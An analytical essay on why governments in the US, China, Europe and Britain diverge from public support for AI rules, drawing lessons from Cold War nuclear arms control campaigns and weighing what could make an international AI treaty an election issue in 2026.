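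International rules were therefore part of the executives' plan, but the least certain part. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and pacing development more generally. Congress could enact most of these without a treaty.

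The support of several leading AI companies was not enough to change Trump's policy. But chipmakers and investors were on his side, so his refusal doesn't show that industry has little influence. The industry probably has the most influence when it asks for something the president already wants, as it did when it opposed regulation.

### China without elections

Chinese leaders face no national election, so voters can't remove them for ignoring a popular policy. They still pay attention to public opinion, partly because protests can threaten the government. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has shown that they sometimes use nationalist protests in diplomacy. In 1999 the government allowed demonstrations after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided, it prevented protests. Leaders can use protests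 to show a foreign government that they would face trouble at home if they backed down, but the crowd may also turn against them.

Nationalism could affect an AI agreement in the same way. If Xi accepted American inspectors in Chinese data centers, critics might accuse him of giving in to a rival. He could also cite their anger to demand better terms.

Xi has been more positive than Trump about international rules. In July 2026, he said that developing and governing AI should be a global effort and criticized the "overstretching" of national security (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). At the White House in September, he said that AI must always remain under human control (The Business Times, 2026, *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit*).

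Public pressure is unlikely to explain China's support for global AI rules, since Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey preferred national ones. China's position in the AI race explains more. CSIS argues that the Chinese government sees UN rules as a way to weaken American leadership in AI and gain influence, especially with developing countries. China also objects to American controls on chip exports, and global rules would give it another place to challenge them. Xi may also be worried about losing control of AI, but his statements so far have committed China to little, and accepting inspections would be better evidence of that concern.

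### Europe and Britain

The European Union has gone further than the United States in making binding AI rules. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses of AI and requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Because it applies in all 27 member states, it is the closest thing to binding international AI rules. But it exempts systems built only for military, defense or national security purposes, which shows how reluctant governments are to accept shared rules in those areas.

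European governments also worry about competition. While they were negotiating the EU's AI Act in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany both had young companies that hoped to compete with the American leaders. Two years later, the European Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, as part of a wider effort to make European companies more competitive.

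In Britain, a government with a large majority could ratify an AI treaty fairly easily. It has to put the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and can normally go ahead unless either house objects. British ministers therefore have no equivalent of the US Senate to blame if they fail to act.

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. That December the campaign group ControlAI announced that more than 100 parliamentarians supported binding rules for the most powerful systems. The government usually replies that existing regulators cover most uses of AI. This is a better reply to concerns about a biased hiring program than to concerns about a model that its own developer can't control.

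Britain also has reasons to stay close to Washington. In February 2025 it joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, saying the text did not adequately address global governance and national security. In September it signed a technology agreement with the United States, and American companies promised £31 billion of investment alongside it. Ministers have not said they delayed the AI bill to protect these ties, but a government that wanted such investment would have reason to be careful about regulating AI.

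People in all these places favor AI regulation, but their governments have chosen quite different policies, which fit their positions in the AI race fairly well. The leader rejects global rules, its closest rival supports them, and the European Union regulated when it had few leading companies to protect. Four cases can't prove that position decides policy, but differences in public support explain these policies even less well.

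### Whether leaders are right to ignore the public

A defender of the administration could say that ignoring the polls is part of a leader's job. Few voters know how inspectors would check a data center or how close China is to the United States in AI, and they expect officials to handle such questions. Most Americans want both safety and a lead in AI, so any president has to disappoint them on one. If a pause let China gain a decisive military advantage, the voters who had supported it would blame the president.

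This is a good defense of refusing to pause alone, which both games support unless losing control would be extremely harmful or the leader is very far ahead. It is also a fair answer to the claim that Trump must follow the polls and sign a treaty, since Americans are evenly split between international and national rules.

But the administration has rejected global governance in general, not just a pause that only the United States would observe, and Trump has said he would rather not cooperate with China on the technology at all. The danger of cheating is a reason to insist on verification and fund research that would make it cheaper, rather than to avoid finding out what inspections China would accept. The United States would give up little by holding preliminary talks, though China might use them to stall.

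Intelligence officers may be the best judges of how far China trails the United States, and engineers of how likely an AI system is to escape control, but neither group has special authority to decide how much risk of catastrophe Americans should accept for a longer lead. That choice depends on what people value, and most voters in the Change Research poll preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead.

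Leaders who rely on secret information could make their judgment easier to trust by showing their estimates of China's progress to members of Congress from both parties, or by letting independent experts with security clearances review them. The public still couldn't check the estimates itself, but it would no longer have to rely only on the people who had already made the decision.

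## Nuclear arms control as a test of public pressure

Rival countries can sometimes reach agreements. During the Cold War, the United States signed several treaties with the Soviet Union to limit nuclear weapons, even though it distrusted the Soviets and was trying to stay ahead of them. American officials worried that the Soviets would cheat, but most of the public wanted limits anyway.

Three nuclear arms control proposals had high public support but met different fates. In 1963 the Senate approved a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear tests. In the early 1980s a mass movement for a "nuclear freeze" probably hurried Ronald Reagan into arms talks but never won a freeze. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which was probably the most popular of the three proposals.

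Jeffrey Knopf organized fellow students for the nuclear freeze campaign, then became a political scientist and studied whether such protests had changed American policy. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) concludes that protests matter most before serious negotiations begin, when they can force a government to do something about the arms race and sometimes to take up a particular proposal. Once serious negotiations are under way, protesters have little influence on the details. If the negotiators reach a deal, campaigners can help a president who wants the treaty get it through the Senate.

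### The test ban of 1963

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how fallout spread for hundreds of miles and reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Radiation contributed to the death of one crew member.

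Fallout from later tests also reached American children through milk. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, fell on pastures, where cows ate it with the grass. The body treats strontium much like calcium, so strontium collects in bones and teeth. Researchers in St. Louis collected children's baby teeth from parents and found that strontium-90 levels had risen with the testing. The fear of fallout was reasonable, given that a 2001 government study cited by Burr and Montford tentatively concluded that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

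The polls fit poorly with the idea that frightened parents made the American government stop nuclear testing. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a doctoral thesis that draws on more than 500 opinion surveys, found that from 1946 to 1963 an average of 60 percent wanted American tests to continue and 28 percent opposed them. The share of people who knew what fallout was rose from 17 percent in 1955 to 56 percent in 1961, yet support for testing stayed fairly steady.

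Most people did not want the United States to stop nuclear testing alone, but when asked a different question, a majority favored an agreement under which the Soviets would stop too. Graham thinks activists hurt their cause by campaigning for a unilateral halt, which few people supported, because this hid the much stronger support for an agreement.

Harris (1963), in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, found the same combination in a national poll taken shortly before the final negotiations. Forty-seven percent favored a test ban agreement without conditions, and another 26 percent favored one if the Soviets kept their word, accepted inspections or agreed to American terms. Only 17 percent were opposed. But 82 percent also approved of President Kennedy's decision to resume testing in 1961, after the Soviets had broken a three-year moratorium. Only 10 percent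 cited reducing fallout as their reason for wanting an agreement, while 17 percent cited the risk of nuclear war or "world suicide".

Graham found that in open-ended poll questions between 1956 and 1961, between 1 and 5 percent of Americans named nuclear testing as an important problem or election issue. When pollsters raised the subject themselves, an average of 34 percent said it interested or concerned them.

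But a small minority cared a great deal and was well organized. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began in 1957 with a newspaper advertisement signed by 48 prominent Americans. Women Strike for Peace followed in 1961. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later credited these two groups and the chemist Linus Pauling, rather than the government's own arms control officials, with persuading Kennedy. Wiesner was in a position to know, but he may have overstated his allies' role in hindsight.

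The pressure on Washington had begun under Dwight Eisenhower, and much of it came from abroad. In May 1954 Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". History News Network quotes his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, conceding that there was "a popular and diplomatic pressure for limitation of armament that cannot be resisted". Knopf argues that Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred other ideas, such as his "Atoms for Peace" plan, and that protest at home and abroad made a test ban the top priority. Graham agrees that opinion mattered but gives more weight to the public's steady support for an agreement with the Soviets than to the protests over fallout.

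Kennedy had strategic reasons of his own. Burr and Montford's documents show that he and his advisers wanted to keep China from building a bomb, or at least to isolate it if it did. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, worried about a West German bomb and was also quarreling with China. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought both men close to a nuclear war that neither wanted. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

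The activist Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of SANE, took an unusually direct part in the diplomacy. Lawrence Wittner recounts in *Looking Back* that Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, urged Kennedy to give a major speech on peace, and supplied a draft. Kennedy gave the speech at American University in June 1963, Khrushchev admired it, and negotiators reached agreement the following month. This is good evidence that an activist can matter, but Cousins had access to both leaders and was not threatening either with lost votes.

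Disagreement over inspections prevented a complete ban. The United States considered 8 to 10 inspections a year enough to deter secret underground tests, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6, but Khrushchev would accept no more than 3. The negotiators therefore banned only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect without inspections. This outcome fits Knopf's claim that the public has little influence over details. Graham found that Kennedy learned how strongly Americans supported a test ban agreement only after he had decided to settle for a limited one. Better polling might have encouraged him to hold out longer, but it would not have made Khrushchev accept more inspections.

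Kennedy then worked hard to win Senate approval for the treaty. The thesis *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963* reports that he privately said approval would be "almost in the nature of a miracle". He backed a citizens' committee that Cousins organized and lobbied skeptical Republicans. He also won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, by accepting their conditions of continued testing and better monitoring. Everett Dirksen, the Senate Republican leader, supported the treaty. On September 24 the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

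It's hard to say how many of those votes Kennedy's campaign won. NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty*, a news report from July 29, says officials already expected at least 80 votes, the number the treaty got eight weeks later. Those officials may have been trying to create momentum, and they may have been counting on the campaign. But the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* probably overstates Kennedy's influence when it says he convinced "a fearful public", since nearly three quarters of Americans had favored an agreement before there was a text.

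The treaty ended most of the fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Both superpowers continued testing underground, and The New York Review of Books later called the result "a bonanza for the military and its industrial allies". *From Activism to Apathy* describes how public involvement with nuclear weapons then fell and stayed low until the late 1970s. People had been able to find fallout in their milk, and once a limited agreement removed that harm, much of the pressure for a broader agreement went away.

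### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 several American peace groups were campaigning for the United States to stop building nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher, told them that most Americans would agree if they asked the Soviet Union to stop as well, a point that many opponents of testing in the 1950s had apparently missed. She proposed that both countries halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons.

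Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how quickly support for a nuclear freeze spread. In November 1980, the proposal won in 59 of the 62 Massachusetts towns that voted on it. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed it, and that June nearly a million people joined a demonstration in New York. That fall, the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, covering about a third of the American electorate. It lost in one state and three localities.

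These votes had no power over foreign policy, but they showed that the support found in polls was real. In five polls from 1983, an average of 72 percent favored the freeze and 20 percent opposed it, almost the same as in 1982. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures had endorsed the freeze.

The White House took the movement seriously. Wittner quotes David Gergen, then its communications director, who recalled that many officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their defense plans. Robert McFarlane, later national security adviser, said officials feared for their weapons budget in Congress and for the 1984 election. From the spring of 1982 an interdepartmental group worked to counter the movement's influence on the public, as *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* also reports. Reagan claimed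 that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets controlled it.

But Reagan also changed how he talked about nuclear war. Some of his officials had talked about fighting and winning one. In April 1982, shortly after two senators announced a freeze resolution, he said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters that he was with them. In June the administration opened talks with the Soviets on long-range weapons. Knopf argues that Reagan had wanted to finish a large buildup first and that the freeze movement made him negotiate sooner.

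European governments had also been pressing Reagan to negotiate. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* dates the first signs of public influence to early 1981, when West European leaders wanted talks on missiles in Europe and the administration was split over whether to hold them. Those talks began that November, before the American movement reached its peak. The freeze campaign therefore explains the timing of the talks on long-range weapons more convincingly than it explains Reagan's willingness to negotiate at all.

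In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, after amendments had weakened it. Reagan called the result "greatly improved" but still not something he could "responsibly support", according to Press' *N-freeze call fails to thaw Reagan* (1983). The Republican Senate rejected a similar resolution. By then Reagan had responded to the fear of nuclear war with his own plan for a missile defense, which critics called "Star Wars". People who wanted to be safer from Soviet missiles could now support either the freeze or the president's plan.

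In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, and Reagan won 49 states and about 59 percent of the vote. If 72 percent of voters still favored the freeze, the two shares add up to 131 percent, so at least 31 percent of voters, or about half of Reagan's supporters, must have favored it and voted for him anyway. Many presumably cared more about the growing economy. Others may no longer have seen much difference between the candidates on the issue, since Reagan had said that nuclear war must never be fought.

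Wittner gives the movement far more credit than the election suggests. He argues that Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, faced pressure from both the protesters and Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the freeze campaign had achieved its aims by the early 1990s. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their medium-range missiles and in 1991 to make large cuts in long-range weapons.

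By the late 1980s, however, the movement had largely disappeared from public view, so it can hardly have been the main pressure on Reagan when he signed the 1987 treaty. The most obvious change was in Moscow, where Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and made concessions that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Wittner argues that Western activists had influenced Gorbachev, who said so himself. This may be partly true, but a Soviet leader who wanted goodwill in the West also had good reason to praise its peace movement. Supporters of Reagan's military buildup argue instead that the cost of competing with it led the Soviets to negotiate.

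Reagan's own feelings also mattered. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". That fall he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if "arms control remains an issue", perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. His words suggest both a personal wish and concern about public opinion. Knopf thinks the movement may have helped bring out Reagan's existing dislike of nuclear weapons. I find that more plausible than the idea that it forced an unwilling president to disarm.

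### The treaty the Senate rejected

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 was meant to extend Kennedy's test ban to underground tests. It provided for a worldwide network of monitoring stations and a right to request inspections. President Clinton sent it to the Senate in September 1997. Polls put support at 70 to 80 percent or higher, with majorities in favor in nearly every state. Approval required two thirds of the Senate, but on October 13, 1999, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 voted against it.

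Most of the public barely noticed the Senate's rejection of the test ban treaty. The Pew Research Center's *Senate Test Ban Vote Little Noticed, Less Understood* (1999) describes a poll of 1,022 adults that began two days after the vote. Half had not heard about it, and only 21 percent had heard a lot. Forty-seven percent called the rejection a bad thing and 26 percent a good thing. Since roughly 80 percent had favored the treaty, many of its supporters evidently weren't willing to call its rejection a bad thing.

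The same poll also shows that ratings of importance can be misleading. Fifty-six percent said it was very important to hear where presidential candidates stood on a test ban treaty. Of the twelve issues the center compared, only health insurance for the uninsured scored higher. A politician who saw only this result might have expected the vote to cause an uproar.

Voters were less divided by party than senators were. The Pew Research Center found that Democrats disapproved of the vote by 57 to 18 percent, while Republicans split evenly, at 37 percent each. Among people who had heard the reasons for the vote, 35 percent approved of it, compared with 21 percent of the rest. The opponents' case may have persuaded some of them, but Republicans had also followed the vote more closely, so part of this difference probably reflects party affiliation.

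Opponents of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty won by organizing senators before the public was paying attention. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, by a campaigner for the treaty, describes how. For two years Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on it until Clinton sent him two unrelated agreements. Meanwhile, Senator Jon Kyl quietly collected commitments to vote no. By mid-September 1999 he had 34, enough to block the treaty.

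Democrats did not know this and were still demanding a vote. On September 29 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered them one, with only days for hearings and debate. Democrats knew the offer was risky but accepted it after negotiating a little more time. Refusing would have been embarrassing after they had complained for months about the delay, and some hoped that Republicans would not dare to vote against such a popular treaty.

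Clinton's campaign for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty came too late. He had called the treaty a priority but never appointed anyone to coordinate support for it, and his impeachment and the war in Kosovo took up much of the preceding year. By the time his lobbying was fully under way in early October 1999, most of the senators he needed had promised to vote no. Sixty-two senators, including 24 Republicans, then signed a letter asking to postpone the vote. But changing the schedule required unanimous consent, and a few conservatives refused.

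Four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and 32 Nobel laureates in physics endorsed the treaty. More than 120 newspaper editorials supported it and fewer than 10 opposed it. But it had no mass movement comparable to the freeze, and experts were divided. Six former defense secretaries opposed it. The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories expressed some doubts in their Senate testimony, and opponents used these doubts effectively.

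Many Republicans also thought the treaty was a bad idea. They argued that the United States might not be able to keep its weapons reliable without testing them, that other countries could hide small tests, and that determined governments would build bombs whatever they had signed. Kagan (1999), in *Senate Republicans' Finest Hour*, called the rejection "the most responsible and courageous action" by the Senate since 1991. On this view, the senators did what representatives should do when the public favors something dangerous. The argument would be stronger if the senators had allowed more time to examine the treaty. Richard Lugar, a Republican foreign policy specialist who voted no, admitted that many senators knew little about it.

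The day after the Senate voted on the test ban treaty, a speaker at an Arms Control Association event wondered whether Republican senators could be held accountable for opposing 80 percent of the public. Al Gore used the treaty in the first television advertisement of his 2000 presidential campaign, but other issues decided the election, and George W. Bush, who opposed the treaty, became president. In 2012, a survey found that 84 percent of Americans still favored the test ban, but the Senate had not voted on it again.

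### Why similar support had different results

| | Test ban, 1963 | Freeze, 1980–84 | Comprehensive ban, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 73% | 72% | About 80% |
| Salience | Rarely named as a top problem, but fear of war rose after the missile crisis | High in 1982 and 1983, then falling | Half the public missed the vote |
| Organization | Active national groups for six years | Mass movement with local branches and ballot measures | Experts and advocacy groups, no mass movement |
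| Political leaders | Senate leaders of both parties in favor | Most Democrats in favor, president opposed | Nearly all Democrats in favor, nearly all Republicans opposed |
| President's actions | Sought a treaty and campaigned for it promptly | Softened his language and opened talks | Sought a treaty and campaigned late |
| Result | Approved, 80–19 | No freeze, but probably earlier talks | Rejected, 48–51 |

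Graham proposed a rule for predicting such results from the level of public support. When 60 to 69 percent favor a policy, opinion can overcome powerful opponents inside the government. At 70 to 79 percent, it makes the political system act and deters opponents from challenging the decision. At 80 percent or more, it overcomes all opposition. Graham derived the rule from nuclear decisions between 1945 and 1980, and it fits the 1963 treaty well but not the freeze. Ten years after Graham wrote, 51 senators voted against a treaty that, under the rule, should have been almost impossible to oppose.

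The cases differ mostly in the other rows of the table. In 1963 the issue had an organized following, the danger of nuclear war was fresh in people's minds, and the president and both parties' Senate leaders wanted the same treaty. The freeze had the largest movement of the three, but the president was hostile to it, and it won changes he could make without accepting its main demand. In 1999 the public paid little attention, and the parties were so divided that opponents of the treaty had little to fear from their own side.

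The cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, because too many things changed at once. The 1963 treaty might have passed without SANE if Kennedy and Dirksen had still supported it. The 1999 treaty might have failed even if a million people had marched for it, because Republican senators had grown more hostile to arms control. The 1963 treaty also let the laboratories keep testing underground, while the freeze and the 1999 treaty would have ended testing altogether, so the armed forces and their allies in Congress had more reason to resist the later proposals.

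Support may also have made a difference. All three proposals were popular, so there is no unpopular one to compare them with. Kennedy could hardly have built his campaign on a treaty that only 30 percent of the public wanted, and the freeze would not have worried the White House if it had lost those referendums. Public pressure may rarely work without high support, even though high support is clearly not enough.

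Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, statistically analyzed when the United States was willing to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War and found that protest was a significant source of decisions to seek them. This is better evidence than any one episode, and it concerns the stage where he also found the most influence in his case studies. But people protest more when nuclear war seems more likely, and the same danger can make a president want talks. A statistical model can adjust only for influences that researchers can measure, and a president's private fears are hard to measure.

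## What could make international AI rules decide votes

AI decided very few votes in 2026, so a treaty on AI can hardly have decided any. Five things could change that: a disaster, a convincing link between a treaty and people's everyday worries, a clear difference between the parties, voters who organize around the issue, or a recorded vote in Congress. A disaster would probably have the largest effect, but which way it moved votes would depend on whom people blamed. A recorded vote is the easiest of the five to arrange.

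Public attention to AI jumped in September 2026, and within three weeks the United States and China had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The dates mostly suggest that something other than public alarm moved the two governments.

### A disaster

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland stressed in *After Disaster* (1997) that officials and the public learn of such events at about the same time, so officials have little chance to play them down. Groups that already wanted a new policy can then present it as the answer.

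In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had argued about oil spill laws for more than a decade, but it passed a major one 17 months after the spill. Everyone could see the damage and knew which company had caused it, and members of Congress already had bills to work from. Birkland found that disasters did less to change policy where no organized group was ready to use them.

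The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 is a closer comparison, because it led to international rules. Radiation reached Sweden before the Soviet government admitted the accident. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to warn each other of nuclear accidents that could harm their neighbors. A convention on plant safety was evidently much harder to agree on. It took until 1994, and it left each country in charge of its own plants.

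Attention also fades before negotiators can finish. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Experts worry about a problem that most of the public ignores.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, and many believe that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People learn what a solution would cost, including what they would have to give up themselves.
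4. Interest falls as some people get discouraged, feel threatened or become bored.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than before the alarm, and organizations founded during the second stage may keep working on it.

An AI treaty would reach the third stage when people heard that it might delay new medicines or lower the value of their retirement savings, probably while negotiators were still working on it.

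Downs expected public interest in a problem to fade when the problem harms only a minority, when its causes benefit many people, and when it stops being exciting. AI benefits many people, but it keeps producing dramatic news, so interest in it may last longer than usual.

Some AI disasters would not be focusing events. If investigators took eight months to discover that an AI system had started a regional power failure, officials would learn the cause before the public did, and voters would hear about it months after power had been restored.

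### Worries people already have

Campaigners could make a treaty matter to voters without waiting for a disaster by connecting it to harms that people already feel. Voters would have to believe that those harms come partly from abroad and that their own government can't fix them alone.

Public fear helped build support for the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. People were already afraid of skin cancer, and chemicals from a spray can in one country could thin the ozone above another. The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0. It also helped that manufacturers were developing substitutes and that the main American producers had come to support international limits.

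The harms from data centers are harder to connect to a treaty because they have domestic remedies. Before the midterms, Republicans in Congress proposed the Ratepayer Protection Act to stop data centers from passing the cost of grid upgrades on to households and small businesses, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). The bill failed, and its sponsor, Senator Jon Husted, lost his seat, but the proposal addressed the complaint without involving any other country.

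Job losses offer a slightly better link between international AI rules and votes. If one government taxed or slowed automation alone, companies might move their work abroad, so workers could have a reason to want several governments to act together. Nobody seems to have tested whether this argument persuades voters.

AI-assisted terrorism and cyberattacks are the most natural case for international rules, because attackers in one country can harm people in another. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts told ABC News that terrorism endangers both the United States and China. However, most voters have never experienced an AI-assisted attack, so they start with a weaker sense of harm from these attacks than from a higher electricity bill.

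An experiment could compare these arguments by showing some voters an ad about a treaty alone, others an ad linking it to jobs, and others an ad linking it to cyberattacks. Researchers would then ask everyone to choose between two candidates who disagreed about the treaty. An argument that raised support for the treaty but didn't change anyone's choice of candidate would be of little use to campaigners.

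### A choice between the parties

The political scientist John Petrocik argued in 1996 that parties "own" the issues voters trust them to handle, and that candidates benefit when an election is about the issues their party owns. Neither party owns AI yet, since more Americans trust neither party on it than trust either one.

In early September 2026, Barack Obama urged Democrats to make AI a campaign issue. He advised them to offer a plan for safety and for protecting children, and to think concretely about where AI might eliminate jobs (*While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*, 2026). A party could follow this advice, and become the party voters most associate with AI, without proposing a treaty.

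Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (skeptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy. They were far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Voters therefore had a fairly clear choice between the parties on data centers in 2026, but not on an AI treaty.

Of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats were known the next day, 13 counted as AI enthusiasts in Newsweek's ratings. That figure means little without the share of enthusiasts among Republicans who won. If that share was also about 87 percent, the losers were typical of their party in this respect.

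Voters can take years to divide along party lines on an issue after politicians do. In the early 1970s, both parties in Congress had many members on each side of the abortion question. The politicians divided by party first, and their voters followed over the next two decades.

Democrats may not offer a clear position on AI soon. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to divide over AI because many different kinds of Democrats won in 2026 without agreeing on much. They think voters will judge the results in 2028, when the party will have controlled Congress for two years and will find it harder to blame Republicans for inaction.

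### Voters who keep watching

In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that legislators try to predict how inattentive voters would react if an opponent or a campaign group told them about a decision. An organized issue public makes that threat more believable because its members follow the issue between elections and can alert other voters.

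Cuban Americans who supported the embargo on Cuba had this kind of influence for decades. About seven in ten Americans wanted to end the embargo in 2015, but Congress kept it. Many of the embargo's strongest supporters lived in Florida, which often helped decide presidential elections. They had an easier job than supporters of international AI rules, though, because they only had to prevent a change.

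AI's issue public, the voters who care strongly about it, is still small. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which less than half a percent of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote. In a state with 4 million voters, half a percent is 20,000 people. If all of them switched from one Senate candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates would change by 40,000 votes, or one percentage point.

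The real effect would be much smaller, because many of these voters would already support the candidate closer to them on AI, and few would be thinking of a treaty. But the calculation helps explain why Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network, describes politics as "stitching together intense voters".

Supporters of AI safety outspent their opponents in the midterms. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future, an opposing PAC, started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Safety groups can pay for ads that alert voters, but once the ads stop, a senator who knows that only a few donors care has little reason to fear the next election.

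AI's critics also disagree about what to demand. Gage counts six factions in AI politics, including people focused on safety, people focused on ethics, and populists of both the left and the right. Even critics who agree on the danger disagree about strategy. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a debate over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. Supporters of the second strategy might oppose a treaty that froze every company's position.

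### A vote on the record

Arnold thought voters could hold a legislator responsible when they noticed an effect, connected it to a government action, and could see what their own representative had done. A recorded vote shows them what the representative did.

The 2010 House vote on Barack Obama's health care law shows that a single vote in Congress can hurt legislators at the next election. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that Democrats who voted for the law did worse in that year's midterms than otherwise similar Democrats who voted against it. Voters saw the law's supporters as further from their own views. The researchers' simulations suggested that the law may have led the party to lose its House majority.

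A president may give way when his own party is about to vote against him. In 2025 Donald Trump opposed a bill to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Four House Republicans joined Democrats to force a vote, and two days before it, Trump told his party to support the bill. The House passed it 427 to 1. An AI treaty would be much harder, because the public already cared about the files and releasing them took only one simple law.

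Even without a treaty to approve, members of Congress can vote on a resolution urging the president to open talks, or on money for research into inspecting data centers. Democratic leaders can schedule such votes once the new Congress meets in January 2027. Hashim and colleagues report that House Democrat Greg Casar promised before the election to call AI executives to testify in Congress. Hearings would attract attention, but members can attend them without taking a position.

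Whether voters can use a vote to choose between legislators depends on how the measure is worded. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision restricting state AI laws. The decision was a real one, but it didn't help voters choose between senators, because nearly all of them voted the same way. A resolution saying that AI should be safe would have the same problem.

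An early vote can also hurt a treaty. In July 1997, a few months before negotiators completed the Kyoto climate agreement, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any such agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or that required no new commitments from developing countries, which included China. President Clinton never sent Kyoto to the Senate. Supporters of an AI treaty would therefore be wise to ask for talks on limits that bind both the United States and China, and to avoid a vote on a pause that China could ignore.

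### From Coxon's resignation to Shenzhen

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry. He said both companies were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

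Coxon's post had 104 million views by the next day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). But a view can last a second, and many of the viewers can't vote in American elections.

Politicians and executives reacted within days. Obama gave his advice to Democrats around the same time, and on September 12 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, with support from other executives. Trump played down the danger on September 13. Coxon then argued for international rules and said he hoped the United States and China would slow down together.

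Trump's officials were already preparing for a visit by Xi Jinping. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on September 20 that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He spoke after trade talks with a Chinese vice premier in New York.

Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24. Trump had posted on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Late the next day, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which is due to meet by November.

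In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments described these agreements in nearly identical words. The main difference was that the American statement called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel.

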